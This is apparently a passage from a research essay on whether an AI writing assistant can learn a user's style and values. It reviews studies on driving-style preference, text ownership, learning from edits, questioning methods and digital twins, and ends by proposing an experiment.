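Participants tended to prefer the driving style they believed was theirs. Depending on the situation, 80–93% gave their top rating to the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46–67% misidentified their own style. In defensiveness, the style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they thought was theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual driving. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive.

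Enjoying a ride may also have led students to think it matched their own driving, since they gave both ratings in the same interview. In either case, a passenger who asks for a car that "drives like me" may not be satisfied with an accurate copy of their own driving.

The study was small, and its results varied across situations. The difference between own and preferred style was statistically significant overall (p = 0.012), but the test treated each student's choices in the four situations as separate observations. One person's choices tend to be alike, so the p-value overstates the evidence. When each situation was tested separately, the difference was significant in only two. In one of the other two, the students on average preferred a *less* defensive style than their own, because several of them already drove more cautiously than the "defensive" car. One student complained that a car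 had left more room than they would have, although it was copying their own driving. Six students apparently gave their own style the top rating in every situation, which would be very unlikely if resemblance made no difference to anyone.

The simulator was also a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen, so passengers couldn't feel the car move. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, used a full car cabin on a moving platform. Ten of their 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness. The researchers secretly recorded how the other 32 steered along a winding country road, then drove them along the same road in four styles and asked them to rate each one out of ten.

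| How the car steered | Satisfaction | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Passively, reacting early to oncoming lorries | 8.34 | 8.40 |
| Along the exact centre of the lane | 7.94 | 7.92 |
| As the participant had steered | 6.96 | 7.06 |
| Sportily, cutting corners | 5.73 | 5.80 |

Participants again preferred a gentler ride to a replay of their own driving. But the replay included every wobble they made in an unfamiliar simulator, while a computer steered smoothly in the other three styles. They may have liked their own style but disliked the wobbles. A copy of Dana's emails would likewise include her typos and hurried phrases, which few people would consider part of what she wants.

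*Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024), by contrast, cites several studies to support the view that drivers like a car to drive as they do. It adds that most drivers don't know which settings they prefer, which would make it hard for a manufacturer to find out by asking.

### Why writing may be different

Basu and colleagues mention earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control, so the same person may want to go slower as a passenger than as a driver. A passenger has to sit through the driving, and so is more like the recipient of an email than its sender. Dana is in the sender's position, because her colleagues are the ones who read her refusals.

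Dana also has a reason to want her emails to sound like her that doesn't apply to the way a car drives her. Colleagues judge her by the emails she sends and compare them with last week's, whereas nobody judges a passenger's character by how the car takes a corner. If her refusals suddenly became warm and chatty, colleagues might wonder what had happened, or suspect that she hadn't written them. She would have this reason even if she thought her usual style too curt.

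Passengers also tend to agree that a calmer ride would be an improvement, but writers want to change their writing in different ways. One manager may wish to be warmer and another to stop apologising so much. A developer could please most people by making every self-driving car slightly more cautious than its owner, but would annoy many by making every email slightly warmer than its sender.

### Feeling that a text is one's own

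People misjudge how closely a text resembles their own writing, much as the students misjudged their driving. Baumler and colleagues asked 81 people to work on texts for which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies. They wrote some alone. For others, they supplied the details, a model wrote a draft, and they edited it to sound like themselves. The researchers measured style with a neural network of the kind Sawant used to compare bloggers. It identified the author of texts written alone 45% of the time from 81 candidates, compared with about 1% by guessing.

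Editing did not move the drafts very far towards each participant's own style. The edited texts were still much more similar to the model's writing than to the participant's unaided writing. They were also more similar to texts that other participants had edited than to the participant's unaided writing. Yet participants considered the edited texts just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone.

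These results can be compared with those of the driving study. In the writing study, preference means how willing participants said they were to use a text for its purpose.

| Correlation between | Driving | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Actual and perceived resemblance | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Perceived resemblance and preference | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The two studies measured resemblance differently, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern is the same. If actual resemblance makes people more willing to use a text only by making it feel more like theirs, the correlation between actual resemblance and willingness would be about 0.244 × 0.774 = 0.19. Resemblance would then account for less than 4% of the variation in willingness, and a developer could improve a model's score on an authorship test while barely changing which drafts people would send.

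Participants may have been right about their style. Baumler and colleagues suggest that participants may have missed traces of the model's writing, or that the network may count features that people don't regard as part of their style. The second possibility fits Nini's findings, since hardly anyone thinks of how often they use "of" and "the" as part of their style. The network may also have underestimated the resemblance, because it compared the edited texts with unaided texts of other kinds. As in the driving study, each participant gave both ratings, so participants may have felt that a text was like them because they were pleased with it.

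Some of the edits suggest that people wanted more than resemblance. One participant added language from a traditional Church of England eulogy. Few people write like that on other occasions, so the edit probably made the text suit a funeral better but resemble the participant's usual writing less. Other participants, though, changed single words, such as "cozy" to "comfortable", because the new word sounded more like them.

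When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 participants chose to edit a model's draft, 20 chose to write alone and three chose to use the draft unchanged. The last figure is probably too low, because the study excluded people who never edited a draft. The participants also invented the details and didn't send any of the texts, so they might be more critical of a draft if it were for vows they were about to read to someone.

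Even imperfect resemblance seems to have some value when people write under their own name. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote an email without help, then a proposal and a cover letter in an editor that suggested one sentence at a time on request. The order of the tasks varied between people. A randomly chosen half also supplied a sample of their earlier writing. GPT-4o described the sample's style in five points, such as tone and sentence structure, and the editor's suggestions followed that description.

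On a seven-point scale, participants rated the texts they wrote with help 0.85 to 1.03 points less their own than the email they wrote unaided. Suggestions in their own style reduced this gap by 0.43 points. Participants who received these suggestions also used more of the suggested text in their final drafts, by about five percentage points. But the style-matched suggestions didn't reduce the effort of writing, or improve its quality as judged by two people and a model.

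This is better evidence than a rating of resemblance because people acted on the difference by accepting more text. But part of the effect may have come from handing over a sample, which only one group did. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people felt more ownership of a text when they had contributed more to the prompt. Giving some participants suggestions based on a stranger's sample would have shown how much of the benefit came from their own style.

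### Which version of a person should reply

An assistant that answers messages for Dana has to compose whole replies, so a mismatch would be more obvious than in a single suggested sentence. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and Marshall, 2026) tested such replies with 20 employees of one large organisation. The ASPECT system reads 90 days of a person's meeting transcripts and chats, then rates the person on 92 statements from a communication-style questionnaire, such as "I like to talk a lot." The employees also rated themselves, then compared three unlabelled replies to each of ten imagined work situations.

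| Basis for the reply | Ranked first | Average rating for fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| ASPECT's profile, with excerpts from the person's record | 42.5% | 3.33 |
| No information about the person | 32.5% | 3.09 |
| The person's own ratings of their style | 25.0% | 2.95 |

Replies based on how people really communicated came first most often, but in more than half of cases the person preferred one of the other two. The difference in rankings between these replies and the generic ones wasn't statistically significant, and the difference in ratings was barely significant. Preferences also varied widely between people. By one count, ten employees generally preferred the replies based on how they really communicated, four preferred the generic ones, two preferred those based on their own ratings, and four had no clear preference.

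The replies based on ASPECT's profile also drew on excerpts from real conversations, and those based on self-ratings did not, so the poor result for self-ratings doesn't show that people describe themselves badly. After seeing the evidence behind their profiles, the employees changed their view of themselves at least partly in 73 of 411 cases and rejected the system's view in 142. In some of the rejected cases, the system had mistaken sarcasm for sincerity, or a job requirement for a trait. One employee pointed out that having to talk in presentations didn't make them talkative.

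A reply that imitates someone's style imperfectly could be worse than one that doesn't try. An employee who disliked the personalised replies compared them to a mask moulded badly to your own face, which is "deeply uncomfortable", whereas a generic Halloween mask is fine. If many people feel this way, their satisfaction may fall at first as a model gets better at imitating them, and recover only when the imitation is very good. Most methods for imitating ordinary writers achieve only partial resemblance, so some users might be better off with a plain, polite default.

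The need for a personal style also seemed to vary with the occasion. Generic replies did better for a last-minute change of schedule and for planning a team celebration, while personalised replies did better for a progress update and for planning a project with a manager. Ten situations are too few to establish a rule. But declining a routine meeting is more like changing a schedule than planning a project, so Dana may care less about the style of her refusals than about the style of more important emails.

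The employees' comments show why a record of someone's behaviour isn't enough to establish what they want. One employee wrote well-structured messages by drafting them carefully, and said this wasn't really who they were but was how they wanted to come across. Another's messages revealed more worry than they liked to show at work. An assistant that imitated these messages would present the first employee as they wanted to be seen, but would repeat the worry the second was trying to hide. The messages alone don't show which case applies to Dana.

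### Starting from the purpose of the email

A model can also write a satisfying email without having seen any of the person's writing. *PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that drafts an email from the sender's answers to questions about how well they know the recipient, which of the two has more power, and what feelings they want to evoke or avoid. Sixteen people used it to write difficult messages, such as one turning down a relative's request for money. They rated its first drafts 5.81 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.31 for drafts they got by prompting the same underlying model themselves.

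The tool prompted them to consider about 11 aspects of the situation per email, whereas their own prompts had mentioned fewer than three. They also spent about ten minutes describing what they wanted, instead of six. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because everybody used the ordinary method first. No version of the tool imitated the participants' writing, so the study can't show whether they would have liked that even more. But it suggests that a draft can have faults that closer imitation wouldn't fix. If Dana has to refuse a meeting with a colleague she offended last week, her model needs to take the offence into account, and four ordinary refusals contain nothing about it.

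The participants' corrections are more informative about tone. The tool saved edits with the reasons for them and offered to repeat them in later emails. Saved corrections included "don't be so sappy", "don't be too humble" and "remove the pleasantries". One participant, asking a supervisor for a three-month extension of a studentship, cut back the draft's praise until it expressed gratitude without flattery. They found this balance very hard to describe but could recognise it. In the later emails, participants made about a third of their revisions by applying a saved correction.

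A correction, unlike a writing sample, expresses a judgement about the text. Someone who habitually writes too humbly can tell a model not to be humble, even though it would learn humility from their old emails. But corrections also depend on the draft that prompted them. "Don't be so sappy" may mean only that the model's default style is sappier than most people like, in which case the correction reveals little about the person who made it.

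### What people say they want

If developers ask people how they want an assistant to behave, the answers may be unreliable. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 office workers pairs of imaginary emails and asked which reply they would rather have a model draft. The emails differed in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. Participants then ranked these four factors by how much each had mattered to them.

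On average they ranked urgency first, but their choices were almost unrelated to urgency and depended mainly on effort. Lai and colleagues then tried to predict all 750 choices using fixed weights for the four factors.

| Source of the weights | Weight on urgency | Weight on effort | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| What participants said | 40% | 30% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
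| What participants chose | 0% | 55% | 61.3% |

Weighting the factors by people's stated priorities predicted choices slightly less well than weighting them all equally. This supports relying on behaviour, but the advantage is only 27 choices out of 750. The weights based on behaviour also appear to come from the same choices they were used to predict, which would inflate their accuracy. Participants had ranked urgency only just ahead of effort, with average positions of 2.06 and 2.18 out of four, so weights of 40% and 30% exaggerate the difference. The weights were the same for everyone, so the comparison doesn't show how well any one person's answers would predict that person's choices.

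The participants' explanations also changed with time. About 20% of the reasons they gave immediately after each choice mentioned urgency, compared with 66% of the accounts they gave when looking back at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember, and that a deadline is a more respectable reason for wanting help than a wish to avoid effort. Dana's statement that she keeps emails short "because people are busy" could likewise reflect the cases she remembers most easily or the reason that sounds more respectable.

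The study was about *when* people want help, so it provides no direct evidence about the style they want. The behaviour it studied also differs from a writing sample, because participants were choosing which help to have, much as the students in the driving study were choosing which car to ride in. Neither study supports copying what people do when they act for themselves. In Dana's case, the results support offering her several drafts and watching which one she sends, even if that draft is unlike anything in her outbox.

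### Writing as Dana and writing to Dana

These writing studies all concern text that people would send. Assistants also write *to* their users, for example when they answer a question or summarise a report. A person's own style may be a poor guide to what they like to read. Shang and colleagues point out that somebody may want concise answers from a model while writing long, rambling emails. Conversely, Dana might want to send two-line refusals but read a full explanation when a supplier misses a deadline.

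There are practical reasons for such a difference. When Dana writes "The budget closes that afternoon", two lines are enough for her because she already knows which budget, why it matters and what would happen if she missed the date. When somebody else writes to her, she lacks that background. A long email also takes her time to write, but she can skim one she receives. Nobody will judge her by incoming text, so her reasons for wanting an email to sound like her don't apply to it.

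At least one system has nevertheless used a person's writing as a guide to what they would like to read. MyScholarQA, a research assistant that infers a profile from a researcher's chosen papers, used the researcher's writing style, among other things, to tailor its reports. This design decision isn't evidence of what readers prefer.

Researchers could measure the difference fairly simply by preparing several versions of the same messages, from very terse to very full, and showing them to each participant on two separate days. On one day, the participant would choose which version to send. On the other, they would choose which version to receive from somebody else. The participant's existing emails would show how they normally write. If all three agreed for most people, a model could safely use a person's sent emails to decide how to write both for them and to them. If the choices for sending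 matched the emails but the choices for receiving did not, developers would need to learn the two preferences separately.

We could also learn about a person from any mismatch between how they write and what they want to read. Suppose Dana keeps her emails short out of respect for her colleagues' time. She would probably want short emails from them too. If she sends two lines but expects two pages in return, she may be putting her own convenience first, or she may be a manager who needs the detail to approve other people's decisions.

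## What other evidence about a person adds to writing samples

Dana's refusals can't show a learner what she likes to read. Her reading tastes, along with other kinds of evidence, could help the learner find out why she writes short, flat refusals. She might do so because she respects her colleagues' time, guards her own, copied a template or types on a phone.

| Further evidence | An example from Dana | What it helps to separate |
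|---|---|---|
| A sample from another situation | A refusal typed at her office computer | The effect of the phone from the other explanations |
| An edit to a draft | She deletes an apology the model wrote | A wish for flat refusals from a lack of time to soften them |
| A reaction in conversation | "Too stiff for someone I've known for years" | A preference about all recipients from one about strangers |
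| A stated reason | "People are busy" | Respect for others' time from guarding her own |
| A well-chosen question | Would she give up ten minutes to save a colleague a day's work? | Respect for others' time from guarding her own |
| An interview or survey | Her views on work, family and fairness | A general value from a preference about emails |

### Contrasting situations

Samples from different situations help only if the learner keeps the situations apart. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, which introduced CIPHER, the method later compared with PROSE. GPT-4 played a user who corrected a model's drafts over 200 rounds. The user wanted a different style for each kind of document, such as a short, informal email about a personal problem and a structured, respectful one for a report to superiors. The researchers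 didn't tell the model which style applied. They counted the tokens (words or parts of words) that the user inserted, deleted or replaced.

| What the model learned | Edits to summaries | Edits to emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Separate preferences for similar documents (CIPHER) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The true preferences, supplied by the researchers | 6,573 | 1,851 |

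CIPHER infers a preference from each substantial edit and reuses it for similar documents. Its best version for each task cut editing by almost a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. Learning one preference for all documents helped with emails, but for summaries it was worse than learning nothing, possibly because the model stuck to a style that was usually wrong. A model that wrote all of Dana's emails like refusals could likewise leave her more to correct than a generic model would.

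Fewer edits didn't mean that CIPHER had inferred the user's preferences correctly. In the version whose emails needed the least editing, the inferred description was closest to the correct preference, out of four, only 36% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Another version reached 49% but its emails needed 50% more editing, although the results varied a lot between runs.

### What an edit reveals

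DITTO has to assume that Dana prefers her own email to the model's draft. If she deletes an apology from a draft, she has seen the draft and chosen to change it. If her refusals were flat only because softening them took too long, she would have no reason to delete an apology that was already there. Another flat refusal in her outbox couldn't rule out that explanation. But the edit doesn't show whose time she is thinking of, because either motive could lead her to delete the same words.

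Simulated users can make learning from edits look easier than it is. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of Gao and colleagues' experiment, first with GPT-4o as the participant and then with people. Participants edited summaries for an assigned audience, such as young children or busy managers. With simulated participants, two methods of learning from edits needed only one edited summary to beat a model that learned nothing.

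With 30 people, one method brought no significant improvement across ten summaries. The other seemed to help, but all eight people in that group had apparently just cut sentences, with little rewording, so Gröner and Chiou didn't trust the result. The simulated participants had rewritten the text thoroughly and consistently, which made their preferences easy to infer. Their summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, while people's averaged 88. The model correctly inferred from the people's cuts that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but it didn't record how long a summary should be, and its later summaries were no shorter.

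This evidence counts more against testing with simulated users than against learning from edits. Gröner and Chiou excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished, 18 for working implausibly fast and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. The participants were also writing for an assigned audience, so the study didn't test their own preferences. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), a theoretical analysis, leaves a human study for future work.

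Edits by people at work have a different weakness, in that they can add facts the model didn't have. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined clinicians' edits to notes that a model had drafted from 30,000 medical consultations. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's information didn't support. A clinician might have added something from an unrecorded conversation. If Dana adds "The auditors arrive at three" to a draft, she is also supplying a fact, and a model that treats it as style may learn to invent reasons.

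Jeong and colleagues couldn't publish the clinicians' edits, so they trained models on simulated ones. Training on all the edits made the models write more unsupported statements. Removing unsupported edits and those that reflected one clinician's personal style largely prevented this and kept much of the improvement. Anyone modelling Dana would need to keep her personal edits, and so would have to tell them apart from the facts she adds. Jeong and colleagues separate changes by the intention behind each one, but they use a language model to infer that intention, which still requires interpreting behaviour, though on a smaller scale.

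### Reactions in conversation

People also respond to drafts in words. If Dana tells the model that a draft is "too stiff for someone I've known for years", it learns that her preference depends on the recipient, which refusals to near-strangers can't show. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train a model on such follow-up messages. Once the user has replied, their method works out how likely the model would have been to write each word of its draft if it had seen the reply first:

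score of a word = log(probability given the request and the reply / probability given the request alone)

Training makes words with positive scores more likely and words with negative scores less likely. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" had strongly negative scores. When the user changed the subject, the scores were close to zero, so the model learned almost nothing from the reply.

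In one test, a simulated user preferred concise, casual summaries that a beginner could follow. The trained model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. But the same language model simulated the user and judged the summaries, and the preferences concerned only style.

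The method also relies on the model's interpretation of the reply. If Dana writes "too cold" and the model associates coldness with a missing apology, it will learn to apologise, even if she only wanted a friendlier greeting. Real users often don't react. Of about 20,000 real conversations in one collection that Kleine Buening and colleagues used, some 6,000 ended after the model's first answer. Training on the rest improved models' general ability to follow instructions, which is different from learning what one person wants. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), using the content of people's feedback from real conversations improved a model's answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

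### Reasons and questions

Dana gives a motive when she says that people are busy, but it may not be her real one. A learner can treat it as a hypothesis and test it by asking, for example, whether she would give up ten minutes to save a colleague a day's work.

The value of a question depends on how differently the rival explanations predict the answer. Suppose that respect for colleagues' time and guarding her own time are equally likely. Suppose also that a manager with the first motive would say yes 90% of the time, and one with the second 20%. The expected information from asking is

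information = H(answer) − average H(answer | explanation)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The learner expects a yes 55% of the time, so its uncertainty about the answer is 0.99 bits. Knowing Dana's motive would reduce that to 0.60 bits on average, so the question should give the learner about 0.4 bits of information about her motive. A yes would make the odds 4.5 to 1 in favour of respect, and a no would make them 8 to 1 in favour of guarding her own time. Asking whether she would leave the apology out of another routine refusal would give no information about her motive if both motives predict the same answer.

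*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this kind of calculation to teach robots. Someone showing a robot how to carry a mug of coffee might keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to people. The robot works out which features the person handled consistently and treats the person's wishes about the rest as unknown. It then asks the person to choose between two routes that differ in the neglected features, and explains what to focus on. In simulations with few questions, identifying the neglected features first gave results up to 30.8% better than a standard method of choosing questions. In a user study, this step and the explanations each helped significantly.

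A similar system would ask Dana about refusing a distressed colleague, because her samples don't show how she would handle that. But it could ask only about features already on its list. Its explanations could also distort her answers. If it told her to concentrate on tact, it would calculate as if she had ignored everything else, but at work she has to weigh tact against speed.

Even well-chosen questions may add only a little to what a learner could assume about anyone. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called CAPE, which asks people how they would like a question answered. CAPE has learned which preferences tend to go together, so someone who rejects a conversational tone may next get a question about formal definitions. On a scale where a generic answer scores 0 and an answer based on the person's complete preferences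 scores 100, CAPE scored 77–87 on four sets of tasks after five questions. A method that asked no questions and assumed everyone had average preferences scored 72–82.

CAPE's five questions therefore added only four to six points. Choosing them based on the user's earlier answers, instead of at random, saved about one question. The users were simulated, and real people's answers would be less consistent. Bose and colleagues also cite earlier research in which leading models tried to find out a user's preferences, and 29% of the attempts produced a worse fit than a generic answer.

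### Descriptions of a person's values

A learner could also use someone's judgements to describe their values. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) used people's ratings of, for example, whether a comment was toxic or an action was wrong. One model turned some of a person's ratings into a short description of their values, called a value profile, and another used the profile to predict the person's other ratings. The researchers measured how much each kind of information reduced the second model's prediction error compared with knowing nothing about the person.

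In the four large datasets, the raw ratings were the most informative, and the best model's profiles kept more than 70% of the ratings' useful information. Demographic details generally added little, except in a survey of political opinions, where party allegiance was a strong clue. Dana could read and correct a profile, as she could PROSE's descriptions, but a profile can predict her ratings well without accurately describing what she cares about.

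Much of the information also wasn't specific to each person. In two of the four datasets, sorting people into eight types worked about as well as giving each person their own profile. Because the profiles came from ratings, the study doesn't show that a model could write equally useful ones from someone's emails.

### Two hours of interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, collected far more information about each person. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. They also completed a general social survey and a personality questionnaire, and played five games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with someone else. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicts each person's answers and choices.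 The researchers removed survey questions that overlapped too closely with the information the model received.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly | Correlation for personality | Average error in the games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| A paragraph by the person about themselves | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
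| The interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Always choosing the most common survey answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, so a short self-description was practically useless for predicting attitudes. Interviews and surveys brought accuracy much closer to the rate at which people repeated their own answers. A fifth of the interview was enough for 67.1% accuracy, but that is still roughly 1,300 words on many subjects, compared with about forty words in Dana's refusals.

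None of this information improved predictions in the games. This matters for inferring values, because giving up money is closer to acting on a value than ticking a box is. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. The model also predicted that people would play more rationally than they did.

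Park and colleagues also came close to separating style from content by having a model turn each interview into bullet points that kept the facts but removed the person's way of speaking. Predictions from these summaries were 68.7% accurate, which preserved about 92% of the full interview's advantage over demographics. So a person's style adds very little once a learner knows what they said. Style might still be informative on its own, because it could reveal some of the same things as the content, but the study did not test style without content.

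### High accuracy with low correlation

Models that imitate real people from such data are often called digital twins. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested them in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from attitudes toward hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation. They gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions, on topics including personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range.

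| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it answered at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

A model can reach an accuracy of about 75% with very little information about individuals. Suppose three managers rate the importance of tact as 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. A model that predicts 5 for all three is off by two thirds of a point on average, so its accuracy is 0.89, but its predictions don't show who cares most about tact. A model that predicts 2, 3 and 4 is off by two points on each rating, so its accuracy is only 0.67, but it puts the managers in the right order and has a correlation of 1.

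Real data can show the same split between correlation and accuracy. In a study of how far people felt they lacked control, using the full set of answers instead of demographics alone raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Correlation is the more useful measure for finding out how Dana differs from other managers. By the formula used earlier for text scores, a correlation of 0.20 would let a learner correctly guess which side of the average someone is on about 56% of the time.

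Zhang and Ma (2026) found a similar pattern with several newer models in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*. Across 17 tasks, accuracy was 68–72%, but correlations across people on a single question were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations across one person's answers to different questions were much higher, but high correlations of this kind are easier to achieve because most people rank things in a similar order.

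For personality, Zhang and Ma found that a selection of relevant answers worked nearly as well as all the available data, so the choice of questions matters more than their number. They also had digital twins write free text in English and Chinese. Richer data brought the content closer to what the real people had written, but differences in language remained. If values strongly determined style, we might expect richer data to bring the style closer too, but the models' own default style could also explain the remaining differences.

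Personal data helped much more in Park and colleagues' survey than in Peng and colleagues' studies, partly because of how answers were scored. Park and colleagues counted only exact matches, whereas Peng and colleagues gave credit for near misses, which narrows the differences between methods. Changing the model made little difference in Peng and colleagues' tests, which included Gemini 3 Pro, but the questions probably mattered. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a broad survey from an interview on similar subjects or from the rest of the survey, while Peng and colleagues used new studies on varied subjects such as luxury goods and online privacy. Dana's answers about her work would therefore be a better guide to how she treats colleagues than to how she votes.

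### An experiment that would settle the dispute

A study in which many people decline the same meeting would test whether style reveals values. To settle the wider dispute, researchers would also need the same people to produce other kinds of writing and make choices that require giving something up. About 1,000 participants, as many as Park and colleagues recruited, would usually be enough to detect a correlation of 0.09. Each would write refusals, requests, bad news and handover notes, some to a junior colleague and some to a director. The researchers would supply the facts, vary the device and the time available, and sometimes mention that the recipient would welcome more detail. Participants would also write a few messages on topics of their choice.

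The participants would complete a values questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, and someone who knew them well would describe their values independently. They would then make choices that required real sacrifices, such as giving up ten minutes of their time to save another participant an hour, or giving honest feedback when flattery paid better. Finally, they would choose between drafts for tasks they hadn't written about, without knowing where each draft came from.

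Several learners would try to predict these results, each with different information about the same person.

| Learner | What it would receive |
|---|---|
| Background | Age, occupation and similar details |
| Style only | The emails with supplied facts, after removal of any reasons or opinions the writer added |
| Content only | The messages on freely chosen subjects, rewritten in neutral wording |
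| Survey | Answers to questions about other subjects |
| Control | The style samples of another participant with a similar background |

For each outcome, the researchers would measure correlations across people and compare them with how consistent the participants' own answers are. The three views predict different results.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Style alone predicts values and costly choices better than background does | Style expresses values |
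| Style predicts which drafts people choose but not their values or costly choices, although survey answers predict all three | The same style fits many intentions |
| Style changes with the device or deadline but not with the recipient's needs, and people choose drafts unlike their own | Writing records habit and circumstance |
| People's own answers and choices change from one session to the next | There was no settled preference to find |

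If the survey learner also failed to predict choices that require a sacrifice, as in Park and colleagues' games, a failure to predict them from style would be little evidence of a weakness specific to style. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would still apply to the experiment, but the experiment needs only the modest assumption that a person probably holds a value when their answers, their sacrifices and their friends' accounts all indicate it.

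The researchers could use the same data to measure underdetermination directly. They could find pairs of participants whose refusals were almost identical and compare their values. If these pairs were no more alike in their values than random pairs, a learner with only the refusals could not tell such people apart. If they were much more alike, the difference would show how much a refusal can reveal about the person who wrote it.
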